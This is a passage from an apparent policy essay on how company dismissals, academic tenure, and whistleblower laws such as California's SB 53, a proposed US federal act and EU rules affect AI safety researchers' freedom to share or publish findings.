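In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information about harder-to-monitor models to the press. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it agreed with their recommendations.

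Later in October, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The House Democrats whose letter Constantin describes asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

OpenAI and the researchers mainly disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation. An independent person could compare the messages with the rules in force that summer, but disappearing messages make that harder. Using them doesn't prove a leak, since many people do so for privacy, but it leaves an innocent researcher with less evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, but it could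 still tell the three researchers privately, in writing, which rules they had broken.

The dismissals matter for publication even though they did not concern a particular paper, because outside evaluators can check findings that a company keeps private, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell those evaluators less.

### Tenure and at-will employment

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who challenges a dismissal has to show that the real reason was illegal. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate how difficult this is with the case of a senior OpenAI safety executive, whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies this, and outsiders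 have no good way to tell which account is true.

A tenured professor has much stronger protection. An American university normally needs a serious reason to dismiss one, such as misconduct or a financial emergency, and has to state its charges and offer a hearing before other academics. A professor accused of sharing too much with METR could answer the accusation before losing the job. However, tenure does not protect a professor's second job at a company, and doctoral students and most postdoctoral researchers don't have tenure.

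### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws limit an employer's power to punish people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but none of the main AI rules gives researchers a general right to publish a suppressed paper.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at advanced AI developers. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They can also report violations of SB 53, which forbids developers from making materially false statements about such risks. The report has to go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, so SB 53 would not ordinarily protect an employee for talking to METR. Large developers must also provide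 an anonymous internal channel for reports.

SB 53 may not last in its present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

Federal protection specifically for AI employees was still only a proposal in early December 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. Negotiators had based it on the committee's version and the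 House-passed version, so it would include the amendment only if they had added it.

A separate law already gives some protection to university researchers with federal funding. It covers employees of federal contractors and grant holders if they tell certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it lists. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Employees can report internally or go straight to an authority. They can go public if the authority fails to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a worrying result from a university laboratory may not involve any breach to report.

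The table shows how these rules apply to four cases, assuming the employee has reasonable grounds for the report and makes it to a recipient the law allows.

| What the employee reports | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company blocked a paper that makes its model look worse than a rival's | No | No | No |
| It blocked a finding that its model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Probably | Only if the company also broke EU law |
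| Its public statements about a catastrophic risk contradict an unpublished result | Yes, if the statements are materially false | Probably, if they hide a serious danger | Only if the statements broke EU law |
| A colleague is about to publish a dangerous method unrelated to the company's models | Probably not | Possibly | Only if publishing would break EU law |

In the second and third cases, the law protects an employee who reports the danger or the false statement to the authority, with the unpublished paper as evidence. It usually would not protect the employee for posting the paper online. OpenAI's economists would have had even less protection for publishing unwelcome findings about jobs, since a forecast of unemployment is neither a catastrophic risk under SB 53 nor a breach of the law. Researchers who want a right to publish such work need to get it into their contracts before they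 take the job.
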